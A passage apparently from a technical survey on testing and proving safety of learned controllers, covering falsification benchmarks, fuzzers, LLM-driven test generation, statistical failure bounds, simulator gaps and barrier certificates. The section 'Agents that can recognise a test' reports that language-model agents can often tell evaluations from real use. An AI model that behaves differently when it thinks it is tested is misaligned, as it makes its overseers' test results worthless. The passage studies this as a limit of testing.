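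With a tolerance of 0.03 and the free format, random sampling was the fastest method that succeeded every time. Its mean of 38.6 runs suggests that about one random input in 39 breaks the requirement. Random sampling needed seven times as many runs in the fixed format, probably because the magnet has fewer jumps to respond to and so fewer chances to fail.

With 0.04 and the free format, only ForeSee found violations. Its mean of 326 runs leaves out the failed trial, and including that trial's 1,500 runs raises the mean to about 443. Khandait and colleagues give no result for random sampling at 0.04, so the competition doesn't show whether it would have succeeded. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues, who used the 2025 results, list it as a failure, but they may have read an empty cell as a zero. FReaK did better than all of these in 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues report that it succeeded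 in every trial of the free format, after an average of 2 runs with 0.03 and 31 with 0.04.

Suppose a team had used only Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser. It would have found violations in every trial with 0.03 and in none with 0.04, and the team might have decided that the controller met the looser requirement. The controller doesn't meet it, as ForeSee, GLLMPro and FReaK all showed. (ATheNA's and ARIsTEO's results for the magnet are less certain than the others, because the competition's validator did not confirm them.)

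### Fuzzers for learning controllers

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared five fuzzers with random testing on a car that has to climb out of a valley, a two-legged walker, and a driving agent in the CARLA traffic simulator. Each method had five 12-hour runs on each task. The table shows the averages for the two harder tasks. "Kinds" is the number of groups that a clustering program formed from the recorded crashes. A "crash" can also be a failure to reach the destination in time.

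| Method | Walker: tests | Crashes | Kinds | Driving: tests | Crashes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 444,764 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 2,377 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 1,909 | 291 | 2.0 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 2,175 | 195 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2,380 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2,217 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 2.0 | 2,067 | 77 | 8.4 |

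For the walker, a random test took about a tenth of a second, so any time a fuzzer spent choosing inputs greatly reduced the number of tests. SeqDivFuzz, which compares each run with earlier ones and stops it if it looks too similar, ran one test for every 60 random ones. MDPFuzz came first, ahead of random testing. It does little calculation between tests and favours starting situations where a small change has a large effect on the reward.

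A driving test took between 18 and 23 seconds on average, depending on the method, so choosing inputs carefully added relatively little time. About 15% of MDPFuzz's tests ended in a crash, compared with under 7% of random ones. But its number of crashes varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 55% of the mean, and the crashes fell into only two groups. G-Model, which generates unusual scenes with a diffusion model, found fewer crashes, but they fell into five times as many groups.

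Even the large crash totals represent far fewer faults. Kang and colleagues count two crashes as different if either the starting situation or the recorded run differs, so one weakness can produce thousands of crashes. The methods had almost no crash-causing starting situations in common, so an engineer with 12 hours will probably learn more by splitting them between two methods than by running one method the whole time.

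### What language models add

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' program, LLM-Falsifier, prompts a language model for one input at a time. With GPT-5 mini, it beat the best 2025 competition program on 12 of 21 requirements and tied it on two. On six requirements, it found a violation in the first simulation of every trial.

They also tested which information helps, using the smaller GPT-5 nano. When the model received only numbered inputs and robustness values, it needed 25 runs on average to break the gearbox's speed requirement, and failed in one of ten trials. With the signal names and the formula, it succeeded every time, after 1.4 runs on average. More feedback helped with harder requirements. One of these limits the car's speed in the first 4 seconds if the engine speed stays low. The average number of runs needed to break it fell from 34 to 10 when the model also received the simulated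 speeds and the moment that determined the robustness value.

The magnet was much harder for the program. GPT-5 mini succeeded in one of ten trials with 0.03, on its 97th run, and never with 0.04. The magnet's only input is a requested position, and the input's name doesn't indicate how to disturb the controller. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also stopped each trial after 100 runs to save money. GLLMPro needed 170 runs on average for the looser requirement, so the limit may explain part of the failure. However, GLLMPro also used a different model and the fixed input format. On two of the gear requirements, GPT-5 mini failed in all ten trials, while random sampling with 1,500 runs succeeded in one of ten trials on the first and three of ten on the second.

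Some of the first-run successes may have little to do with reasoning. On a separate requirement for the magnet, GPT-5 nano found a violation immediately in every trial, even without the signal names or the formula. Many of the test problems have also been public for years, so the models may have seen them in training. Each step on the gearbox took GPT-5 mini about 82 seconds. That wait is worthwhile if a simulation takes an hour, but a simple simulator could run hundreds of random tests in the same time.

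Random sampling is therefore a sensible first step, because it takes little computation and shows how common violations are. If the signals have meaningful names, a few suggestions from a language model or an experienced engineer are a good next step. Testers can then use the slower methods on the requirements that no run has yet broken.

### Finding the cause of a violation

A negative robustness value may come from a bad policy, but it may also come from a formula that is too strict, an error in the monitor or simulator, or a starting situation in which no policy could have avoided the violation. An engineer can usually rule out the simpler explanations within minutes.

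The engineer should first replay the run from inputs saved at full precision and check that those inputs are within the assumed ranges. If they are, a second monitor or a hand calculation can confirm the verdict. The engineer can decide where in the run to look by finding the critical time, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues define as the moment whose signal values determine the robustness value. In the earlier cruise-control table, for example, the final value of 1 comes from the car's speed at 4 seconds, although the trigger occurred at 2 seconds.

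If the verdict is correct, the engineer next watches what happened in the run. The run may be harmless, like the earlier example of a car driving at 30 m/s with a gap of 50 metres. If so, the engineer may change the formula, but only for a reason that would hold for any controller.

To test the simulator, the engineer can repeat the run with a smaller time step and check that the run obeys the relevant physical laws. This matters most for narrow violations. The gearbox violation with a value of −0.2 would mean little if the simulated speed could be wrong by 0.5. A search program makes such cases more likely because it looks for low robustness values, whether they come from the controller or from a flaw in the simulator.

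A crash could still be due to either the policy or the situation. Kang and colleagues separate the two much as Betten and colleagues did, counting a crash only if a second, independently trained policy completes the same task. In 1,000 random tests, their second policies failed none of the valley or walking tasks and 2.5% of the driving tasks.

### Situations that no controller could survive

A search can also establish, without a second policy, that a situation was survivable. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues (2022) first explore the simulator without the controller. Their program tries one action after another. When it reaches an unsafe state, it returns to an earlier state and tries another action, until it finds a run that finishes the task. Along the way it records boundary states, from which some actions lead to failure and others to safety.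 The tester then puts the controller into these states and observes what it does.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s² and makes one decision per second. Braking at once takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres, so the car stops with 5 metres to spare. If it coasts for one second, only 25 metres are left and a collision is certain. A search that tries coasting first will find that every continuation ends in a collision, return to the 45-metre point, and succeed by braking. That point is a boundary state, so a controller that starts there and crashes has made an avoidable mistake. Starting the controller at 25 metres would be an unfair test, because no action could prevent the crash.

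The same idea helps explain a violation that has already happened. The engineer works backwards from the crash and searches for a safe continuation from each earlier state. In the example, a safe continuation exists from 45 metres but not from 25. The wrong decision was therefore to coast at 45 metres, and nothing the controller did in the last second could have prevented the crash.

A safe continuation proves that the situation was survivable in the simulator. If the search finds none, the situation may still be survivable, unless the search has tried every possibility. Unlike the controller, the search can try an action, simulate the result and go back, so it may find a safe run in which the car brakes before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The engineer should therefore check that the actions in the safe run depend only on information the controller had at the time.

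### The smallest change that breaks the requirement

A controller may have no violations in the standard simulator but fail if the plant is slightly different. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) treats this as a search problem called tolerance falsification, which looks for the smallest deviation from the standard plant that leads to a violation. An outer search chooses a deviation, such as a heavier load or weaker brakes, and an inner search looks for a violating run under that deviation.

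For the "on below 20" thermostat, arithmetic can replace the search. Its guarantee of 18 to 22 degrees assumes that the heater adds 3 degrees per step and the room loses 10% of the temperature difference. If the heater adds 3.1 degrees, a room at just under 20 can warm to almost 22.1. If the heat loss is 11%, a room at 20 can cool to 17.8. Any increase in heater power or heat loss can therefore break the guarantee, even though no run in the standard simulator would violate it.

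Suppose the requirement allows 17.5 to 22.5 degrees. If only one quantity changes, the heater can be a sixth stronger (3.5 degrees) or the heat loss a quarter greater (12.5%) without the room leaving this range. But if the heater is stronger and the room also loses heat more slowly, a change of an eighth in each is enough to reach the limit. From just under 20 degrees, with 10 degrees outside, the room then warms to almost 20 − 0.875 + 3.375 = 22.5. Varying one quantity at a time would therefore overestimate the tolerance, so the outer search should vary several together.

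The result is useful only when compared with how accurately the engineers know the plant. If they have measured the heater's output only to within 20%, a tolerance of 12.5% is not enough.

### Retraining on violating runs

Once engineers have found avoidable failures, they can train the controller on them. *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning* (2025) includes the search for such failures in the training of a ship's controller. It expresses maritime traffic rules as STL formulas and uses a search program to find encounters in which the ship breaks them. These difficult encounters, which are rare in ordinary traffic data, become training scenarios. In experiments with two vessels on the open sea, the resulting controllers followed the rules more consistently.

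Developers can also use violations to repair a certificate, a function trained alongside the controller as evidence that the controller is safe or stable. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2025) uses a monitor to find behaviour that violates the required conditions, then retrains the controller and certificate networks on data from those runs. In one case, the share of sampled states that met the certificate's decrease condition rose from 83.13% to 91.32%, but a proof needs the condition to hold at every relevant state.

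Retraining an agent on the crashes one method finds can increase the number that other methods find. Kang and colleagues retrained the walker separately on the crashes from each method, then gave every method another 12 hours to look for crashes. After retraining on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 41.5% fewer, but random testing found 15% more and MDPFuzz 31% more. After retraining on CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found 48% more. Only retraining on the crashes from random testing, MDPFuzz or SeqDivFuzz reduced the number found by most of the other methods, and only SeqDivFuzz's crashes reduced it for all of them, by between 2% and 80%.

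They also tested each retrained walker on 1,000 random situations they had set aside. The original failed in 1.6% of them. After retraining on MDPFuzz's crashes, the walker failed in 1.3%, including 0.9% where the original had succeeded. Retraining therefore fixed about 12 of the 16 original failures and introduced about 9 new ones. With numbers this small, it is hard to tell whether the walker became safer overall.

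These results show why runs used for retraining no longer count as independent tests. Training adjusts the network until it handles those runs, so a later pass may mean only that the network has learned these examples. New runs from the same search method are better evidence, but they can still mislead because the method tends to find the same kinds of situation. Kang and colleagues would have reported a large improvement if they had used only QDFuzz to test the walker retrained on QDFuzz's crashes.

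The old violating runs are still worth keeping, because if the retrained controller fails one of them again, the repair didn't work. To show that it did work, engineers need a separate set of starting states and disturbances not used in training, preferably including some from a different search method. If they keep retraining until a controller passes this set, they have used it to choose the controller and need a new set for the final test.

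## What a set of runs without violations shows

If a tester draws runs at random and finds no violations, they can use the number of runs to calculate an upper limit on how often the controller fails. That limit applies to simulated runs drawn in the same way, so its value for real use depends on how realistic the simulator and the test conditions are.

### The bound for zero failures

Suppose that each run violates the invariant with the same unknown probability p, and that the runs are independent. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean set becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean set would have a probability of only 5%:

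(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the bound is close to 3/n. It is 0.2% for 1,500 clean runs and 0.02% for 15,000.

The bound holds with 95% confidence, which means that if the true failure rate were above it, fewer than 5% of such test campaigns would finish without a violation. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this controller's failure rate is below the bound. To claim that, the tester would also have to state how likely different failure rates were before the test.

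Vacuous passes can make n misleading. In an earlier example, 1,000 runs passed a braking requirement, but the car ahead came within 60 metres in only 12 of them. The 1,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate per run. For the failure rate in runs where the car ahead comes within 60 metres, n is 12 and the bound is 22%.

### How a valid bound can coexist with a known violation

In the falsification competition, random sampling found no violations of the gearbox's speed requirement in ten trials of 1,500 runs each. Random sampling chooses each input independently of earlier results, so a tester can pool the trials into 15,000 runs. This gives an upper bound of 0.02%, or one in 5,000, on the share of inputs that violate the requirement. Several other search programs did find violations.

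The bound was still valid, because it limits how often randomly drawn inputs cause failures but doesn't rule failures out. In the earlier illustration with four high throttle settings, one random input in 10,000 causes a violation. That rate is within the bound, and 15,000 runs would find no violation 22% of the time.

Drivers don't choose throttle settings at random, however. Someone joining a motorway may hold the pedal down for 20 seconds, a pattern that random sampling almost never produces. If no kind of input is more than c times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in the tests. Suppose one trip in 100 includes the four high throttle settings. That is 100 times the rate in the random tests, so the bound of 0.02% becomes 2%.

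The levitating magnet with the wider tolerance of 0.04 may be a second case, although it is uncertain whether random sampling found no violations there. If it found none in any of the ten trials, the 15,000 runs again give a valid upper bound of 0.02% on the violation rate, even though violations exist.

### Several invariants at once

Testers usually check many invariants on the same runs. If they compute a separate 95% bound for each of 20 invariants, each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

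The Bonferroni correction solves this by dividing the 5% by the number of invariants. With 20 invariants, the bound becomes 1 − (0.05/20)^(1/n), or about 6/n, so 1,500 clean runs support a bound of 0.4% for each invariant instead of 0.2%. Doubling the number of runs brings it back to 0.2%.

If no run violated any of the 20 invariants, the tester can skip the correction. "All 20 conditions hold" is itself an invariant, so by the ordinary bound, at most 0.2% of runs violate any of them, and no single invariant can fail more often than that. The tester does need the correction when some invariants failed and the tester reports bounds only for the others, because some of those may have held in every run by luck.

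Choosing among controllers causes the same problem. If a team tests 20 controllers that each fail in 0.2% of runs, about one of them will complete 1,500 runs without a failure. A team that keeps that controller and quotes the uncorrected bound overstates its evidence.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers often state the target for a continuously operating system as a failure rate per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in t hours is e^(−λt). Setting this to 0.05 gives t ≈ 3/λ. A target of one failure in 10⁹ hours therefore requires about 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

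Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission. A system that just met it would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before its first failure. That is over a million years of testing with one copy of the system, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

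Engineers might try to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as they repair a program. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over six repairs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Later work on conventional software did not remove this limit. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be justified scientifically. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

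Running the tests in simulation would save time, but it would measure the failure rate of the simulated plant, not the real one. With 10,000 copies of a simulator, each running at 100 times real speed, 3 × 10⁹ hours would take about four months. To apply the result to the real plant, engineers would have to know that the simulator misses fewer than one failure in a billion hours, and they could not establish that by testing without a similar amount of real operation.

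### Making better use of the runs

Three statistical methods can extract more from a limited number of runs. Each needs an assumption that the tester has to justify.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the tests and then corrects the estimated failure rate for this. Suppose the car ahead brakes very hard on one trip in 10,000. The tester simulates 2,000 trips, half of them with hard braking, and the controller fails in 20 of those 1,000. Hard braking is 5,000 times as common in the tests as in use, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 20/5,000 divided by 2,000 runs, or two per million trips. With ordinary random sampling, the tester would need about 500,000 runs to see one such failure.

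The tester must know how often the dangerous situations occur in use. If hard braking happened on one trip in 1,000, the estimate would be ten times too low. The method also assumes that failures occur mainly where the tester has concentrated the runs. In the example, the 1,000 ordinary trips had no failures, but by the 3/n rule this only limits the failure rate on such trips to 0.3%, which is 1,500 times the estimate of two per million.

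Sequential tests let the tester stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, compares two failure rates that the tester chooses in advance, for example an acceptable 0.1% and an unacceptable 0.5%. After each run, the tester recalculates how many times more likely the results so far are under one rate than under the other. If the tester sets the chances of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection at about 5% each, the controller can be accepted after 734 runs without a failure. Each failure adds about 400 runs to this requirement, and two failures in the first 70 runs are enough to reject the controller.

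This test assumes that the runs are independent and that the failure rate stays the same throughout, so runs from before and after a repair to the controller can't be counted together. The tester also has to choose the stopping rule beforehand, because repeating an ordinary test until it gives a good result makes the error rate much higher than 5%.

Conformal methods bound the robustness value of the next run. Suppose 999 runs have robustness values of 0.8 metres or more. If the next run comes from the same source, each of the 1,000 runs is equally likely to have the lowest value, so the chance that the new run falls below all the earlier ones is at most one in 1,000. If the tester instead uses the tenth-lowest value as the limit, the next run has at least a 99% chance of being at or above it.

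The one-in-1,000 probability assumes that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if the new run takes place in different weather or with a retrained controller. The probability is also an average over all the sets of 999 runs that the tester might have drawn, and it can be higher for an unlucky set. That is why it is lower than the 0.3% that the 3/n rule gives for the same number of runs.

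### Why an optimiser's runs do not count

The formula 3/n requires runs drawn independently from a fixed distribution. An optimiser instead chooses each input based on earlier results, so it may spend 1,400 of its 1,500 runs in one small part of the input space. Those runs test that part thoroughly but provide very little evidence about the rest.

In the competition, Ψ-TaLiRo's Bayesian optimiser found no violation for the magnet with a tolerance of 0.04 in any of ten trials. Entering all those runs into the formula would produce a claim about random inputs that the runs don't support. According to Khandait and colleagues, the optimiser begins each search by sampling 100 points from the input space. If it draws these points independently and at random, only those runs could be entered into the formula. The ten trials would then provide 1,000 usable runs and a bound of 0.3%.

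A failed search by a strong optimiser may well be better evidence than the same number of random runs, because the search targeted violations, but nobody knows how much better. The simplest solution is to run a separate set of random tests after the search and compute the bound from those alone.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, developed a search program that does turn its results into a probabilistic statement. Part-X estimates what share of the input space violates the requirement. It works as follows, with the settings from the 2026 competition:

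1. It starts with the whole input space as one region and simulates at least 20 inputs spread over it, plus 20 that a Bayesian optimiser chooses.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to the robustness values. This is a statistical model that predicts the value at every untested input, together with the uncertainty of the prediction.
3. If the model is confident that the value is positive everywhere in the region, Part-X classifies the region as satisfying the requirement. If it is confident that the value is negative everywhere, Part-X classifies the region as violating.
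4. Otherwise, Part-X cuts the region in half and repeats the process in each half.
5. It continues to sample the classified regions, so that it can correct mistakes, and stops after 2,000 simulations at the latest.

For example, if the model predicts a value of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower end of the 95% range is 2 − 1.96 × 0.5 = 1.02. If the lower end is above zero throughout a region, the region counts as satisfying the invariant. The estimate is the combined size of the violating regions divided by the size of the whole space.

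The mathematical guarantee depends on demanding assumptions: the robustness value varies smoothly within pieces of the input space, the first sample produces an accurate model, and the model's settings are known. In practice, Part-X estimates some of those settings from the same runs. The result is also a share of the input space, which equals a probability only if all inputs are equally likely.

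Khandait and colleagues published Part-X's 95% bounds without analysing them in depth. The competition's fixed input format allows a rough check of these bounds against random sampling, assuming both methods drew from the same inputs. In the table, the share under random sampling is the number of violations divided by the total number of runs, including those in failed trials.

| Requirement | Random sampling: violations found | Estimated share | Part-X: 95% bounds |
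|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox, car speed | 0 in 15,000 runs | below 0.02% | 0 to 0.06% |
| Gearbox, time in second gear | 10 in 741 runs | 1.3% | 0 to 0 |
| Gearbox, engine speed | 10 in 188 runs | 5.3% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| Magnet, tolerance 0.03 | 10 in 2,772 runs | 0.4% | 0 to 13.6% |
| Five cars, minimum gaps | 6 in 8,380 runs | 0.07% | 0 to 0 |

The two methods agree on the car's speed and on the magnet. For the second gear and the five cars, Part-X's upper bound is zero, although random sampling found violations and Part-X found some in all ten trials. That bound would be a serious error in a safety argument. For the engine speed, Part-X seems to overestimate the share.

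The zeros have two plausible explanations. The selected gear is a whole number, so the robustness value jumps where the model predicts a smooth change. The input for the five cars is 40 numbers, and 2,000 runs can't cover a 40-dimensional space. A tester who uses Part-X should therefore compare its bounds with a random sample before relying on them.

### Harms and conditions that the tests leave out

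No number of runs can reveal a harm that the formula omits. The earlier cruise-control formula requires a safe distance from the car ahead. A controller that brakes sharply for no reason would satisfy it in every run. With more runs, the bound would fall towards zero, but the risk of a collision from behind would stay the same.

The NASA study *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems* (Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet, 2010) tested a flight controller with neural networks in 487 simulated runs. The researchers had no requirements document, so they wrote seven general conditions. Six flagged excessive aircraft movement, such as a roll rate above 200 degrees per second, and the seventh flagged outputs that were infinite or not a number. Slightly over half of the runs failed because a value became "not a number". In standard computer arithmetic,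 the comparison "greater than 200" is false for such a value, so the movement conditions alone might have reported no violation in those runs.

The test conditions can also leave out situations that occur in use. The factor c from the gearbox example corrects the bound if a situation is rarer in the tests than in use, but no factor is large enough if the tests never include it. A million clean runs on dry roads give no bound for ice, and the tester cannot detect this gap from the results. Engineers have to find the missing conditions from other sources, such as accident reports and recordings of real operation. The bound also assumes that the controller stays the same, so it no longer applies after an update.

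### From the simulator to the real world

The controller's task may be easier in the simulator than in reality. In *SO-101 Bench* (October 2026), Hickok measured this difference for a low-cost robot arm by building a detailed simulation of it. The arm follows instructions such as placing one object between two others. Four learned policies and one agent based on a language model controlled both the simulated and the physical arm with no change to their networks. None had trained on real data from that arm.

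The simulator ranked the five systems in the same order as the physical tests, but overestimated each system's success rate by 9 to 31 percentage points. The best system succeeded in 29 of 45 physical trials and the best purely learned policy in 24. With 45 trials, each of these rates has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the agreement in ranking may be partly luck.

These figures concern completed tasks, not safety invariants, but they suggest that simulator error could be much larger than the earlier bounds. After 1,500 simulated runs without a violation, the bound is 0.2%. If the simulator were wrong by 9 percentage points, its error would be 45 times the bound, and more simulated runs would not reduce that error. Simulation is more reliable here for comparing two controllers than for estimating how often either will fail.

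The gap between simulated and real performance depends heavily on the machine. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception*, Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier (2026) trained a small controller in simulation to steer a boat towards floating waste. They tested it in matched simulated and outdoor trials under 14 kinds of disturbance, and it still reached its targets to within centimetres. It performed worse outdoors mainly because the simulation modelled the thrusters inaccurately. The boat's electronics limited how quickly the thrust command could change, which the team discovered by measuring the signals to the motors.

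*Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) reports 100 simulated and 100 real trials of each controller. The learned controllers succeeded less often in reality when the task demanded high precision. Another controller transferred well between two simulators, but its success rate dropped drastically on the real machine, where it sometimes sent commands that didn't move the arm. Agreement between two simulators is therefore weak evidence of how a controller will perform on the real machine if both simulators leave out the same physical effect.

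Testers can combine many simulated runs with a few real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines how to compute valid confidence intervals from such a mixture, assuming that the real test situations are independent samples of the conditions in use. In a simple version, the tester runs some situations both in simulation and in reality, measures the average difference between simulated and real success, and subtracts it from the overall simulated success rate.

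Suppose the controller succeeds in 90% of 10,000 simulated runs. The tester also tries 50 of the simulated situations in reality. In ten of them the controller succeeds only in simulation, and in the other 40 the results match. The corrected estimate of the real success rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The 50 real runs alone would give a margin of about 13 points, so the simulation adds very little precision. It would help much more if simulation and reality agreed in nearly every situation.

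An average can also hide the most important failures. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) points out that two policies with the same success rate may differ greatly in robustness, and that some of their failures may be critical. When real runs are scarce, it makes sense to use some of them to test the situations where margins were smallest in simulation, and to keep those runs separate from the random sample needed for the estimate.

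### Agents that can recognise a test

All these calculations assume that the agent would behave the same way in use as it does in an identical test. This is doubtful for agents built on large language models, because they may be able to tell the two apart. They read file names, dates and instructions, any of which may reveal a test, and their training text includes many descriptions of how people test AI systems. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, while the human comparison group scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily act differently in it, but if it does act differently, clean test runs put no limit on its failure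 rate in use. This is less of a concern for a small control policy, which may receive only a few numbers, such as a distance and a speed, and has usually learned nothing about tests. It can still react to an artefact of the simulator, such as sensor readings without noise, but testers can check for that by adding realistic noise or replaying recorded sensor data.

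## Proving the invariant for a fixed controller

A set of clean runs puts an upper bound on a controller's estimated failure rate, but a proof covers every run that meets its assumptions, including those nobody simulated. To prove an invariant, engineers need a controller that has stopped learning and equations for the plant. The proof applies to those equations, so it may not hold for the real machine if they describe it inaccurately. At present, engineers can prove invariants only for fairly small networks and simple plants.

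### A bound that holds forever

Let x be a system's deviation from its target and x⁺ the deviation one step later. Without control the deviation grows by 10% per step, so

x⁺ = 1.1x + u,

where u is the controller's action. A network has learned to imitate the rule u = −0.6x, and its output is within 0.05 of that rule whenever |x| ≤ 1. The invariant is that |x| ≤ 1 at every step.

The network's output is −0.6x + e, where e is an error with |e| ≤ 0.05. This gives x⁺ = 0.5x + e. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The new deviation is again at most 1, so the same calculation applies to every later step, and every run that starts with |x| ≤ 1 stays within that bound. Engineers don't have to know how the network computes its output, because the proof uses only the limit on its error.

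Observing |x| ≤ 1 for 100 simulated steps is much weaker evidence than a proof. Suppose a badly trained network behaves like u = −0.08x, so that x⁺ = 1.02x. From a start at 0.1, the deviation is only 0.72 after 100 steps, so the run passes. The deviation first exceeds 1 at step 117. The one-step calculation reveals the violation without a long simulation, because x = 1 leads to 1.02.

A condition can be true of every run without being inductive. Suppose all runs start with |x| ≤ 0.1, and the network is accurate there but pushes the wrong way when x is above 0.9. A step from 0.95 might then leave the permitted range, so the one-step check of |x| ≤ 1 fails. But the stricter condition |x| ≤ 0.1 is inductive, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1, which means no run gets near 0.9. Much of the work in a safety proof is finding a stricter condition like this.

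Engineers also have to prove that the network's error is at most 0.05. If the network has one input, they can use a grid. Suppose they evaluate the network at 201 points from −1 to 1, spaced 0.01 apart, and the error is at most 0.03 at each. Suppose they can also show from the network's weights that the error changes by at most 4 per unit of x. Every x in the range is within 0.005 of a grid point, so the error is never more than 0.03 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.05. With six inputs, the same grid would have about 66 trillion points, so engineers use solvers that check whole regions at once. Even these can be slow. For networks built from straight-line pieces, the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

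### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that separates the states a run can reach from the unsafe ones. For a system that moves in steps, it has to meet three conditions:

- Every starting state has B ≤ 0.
- Every unsafe state has B > 0.
- No step leads from a state with B ≤ 0 to a state with B > 0.

Every run then starts with B ≤ 0 and stays there, so it never reaches an unsafe state. In the example, suppose runs start with |x| ≤ 0.8 and states with |x| > 1.2 are unsafe. The function B = x² − 1 meets all three conditions. It is at most −0.36 at the start and above 0.44 in the unsafe states. Whenever B ≤ 0, |x| is at most 1, so the next deviation is at most 0.55 and the next value of B is at most about −0.70.

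Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues (2018), in *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems*, use the version for continuous time. The third condition then concerns only the boundary, where B = 0. If the system's state is x and its equation of motion is ẋ = f(x), the condition is

∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0.

The left-hand side is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. A continuous run must pass through B = 0 to become unsafe, but B is always falling there. In a step-by-step model, a single step could jump over the boundary, so engineers have to check every state with B ≤ 0.

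### Letting simulation propose the certificate

Nobody has to guess B by hand. Tuncali and colleagues use simulation to propose a function and a solver to check it:

1. They simulate the closed loop from random starting states.
2. A linear program looks for a function W, here a quadratic one, that is positive and falls along all the simulated runs.
3. The solver, dReal, searches the region between the starting states and the unsafe states for any state where W doesn't fall.
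4. If it finds one, they simulate a run from that state, add the run to the data, and return to step 2.
5. If there is none, they look for a level ℓ such that W is below ℓ in all starting states and above ℓ in all unsafe ones. The solver checks both claims, and B = W − ℓ is the certificate.

The simulations only suggest candidates, so the proof's validity doesn't depend on how many simulations are run or how accurate they are. The proof comes from the solver, which covers all states in the region. If the linear program has no solution, or the loop reaches its limit on attempts, the method ends without a conclusion.

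Tuncali and colleagues applied this to a simulated car that follows a straight path at constant speed. The network receives the car's distance from the path and its angle to the path, and outputs the steering. The car starts within 1 unit of the path and within 11.25 degrees of its direction. They proved that the car never gets more than 5 units away from the path or turns almost 90 degrees from it, however long it drives.

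With 10 neurons in the hidden layer, the procedure took 55 seconds on average, and with 1,000 neurons it took 153. Networks with 300 and 500 neurons took the longest, 746 and 643 seconds, because some individual solver queries ran for over six minutes. The time therefore depends on more than the number of neurons. The car has only two state variables, which keeps the search manageable. The network had trained on a path with bends, but the proof assumes a straight path and so guarantees nothing when the car goes round a corner.

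The network in the solver must also match the one in the deployed program. Tuncali and colleagues ran the simulations in MATLAB, which may compute exponential functions slightly differently from dReal. They assume that the deployed controller uses the same weights and functions as the dReal query.

### Lyapunov functions for trained policies

A barrier certificate can prove that a system never enters an unsafe state, but not that it settles at its target. Engineers prove that it settles by using a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity from the earlier stability tests. The proof must show that V decreases from every state except the target, not just from sampled ones.

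In the one-dimensional example, V = x² falls whenever 0.5|x| + 0.05 < |x|, or equivalently |x| > 0.1. Closer to the target, the network's error can outweigh the correction, so the calculation proves that the system approaches a band around the target but not that it reaches the target. After k steps from |x| ≤ 1, the deviation is at most 0.1 + 0.9/2ᵏ, or about 0.107 after seven steps. An engineer could use this bound to prove that the system meets a requirement to settle within a given tolerance by a deadline.

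A V that falls at every step is often hard to find for a trained policy. A pendulum with a weak motor has to swing back and forth to gain momentum before it can stand upright, so it repeatedly moves away from the target. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) therefore uses a weaker condition. A weighted average of V over the next M steps has to be lower than V now, and the weights must average at least 1. For example, if V is 10 now, 12 after one step and 8 after two, weights of 0.4 and 1.6 give an average of (0.4 × 12 + 1.6 × 8)/2 = 8.8, so the condition holds even though V rises at first.

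V starts as the value function, an estimate of long-term cost or reward that many learning algorithms already produce, and a second network corrects it. On its own, the value function often fails as a Lyapunov function because training discounts later costs. One of the paper's examples is the system x⁺ = 2x + u, with a controller that is optimal for a given discount factor. The system is stable if the factor is above 1/3, but the standard one-step method can prove stability only above 0.809, and the two-step version only above 0.623.

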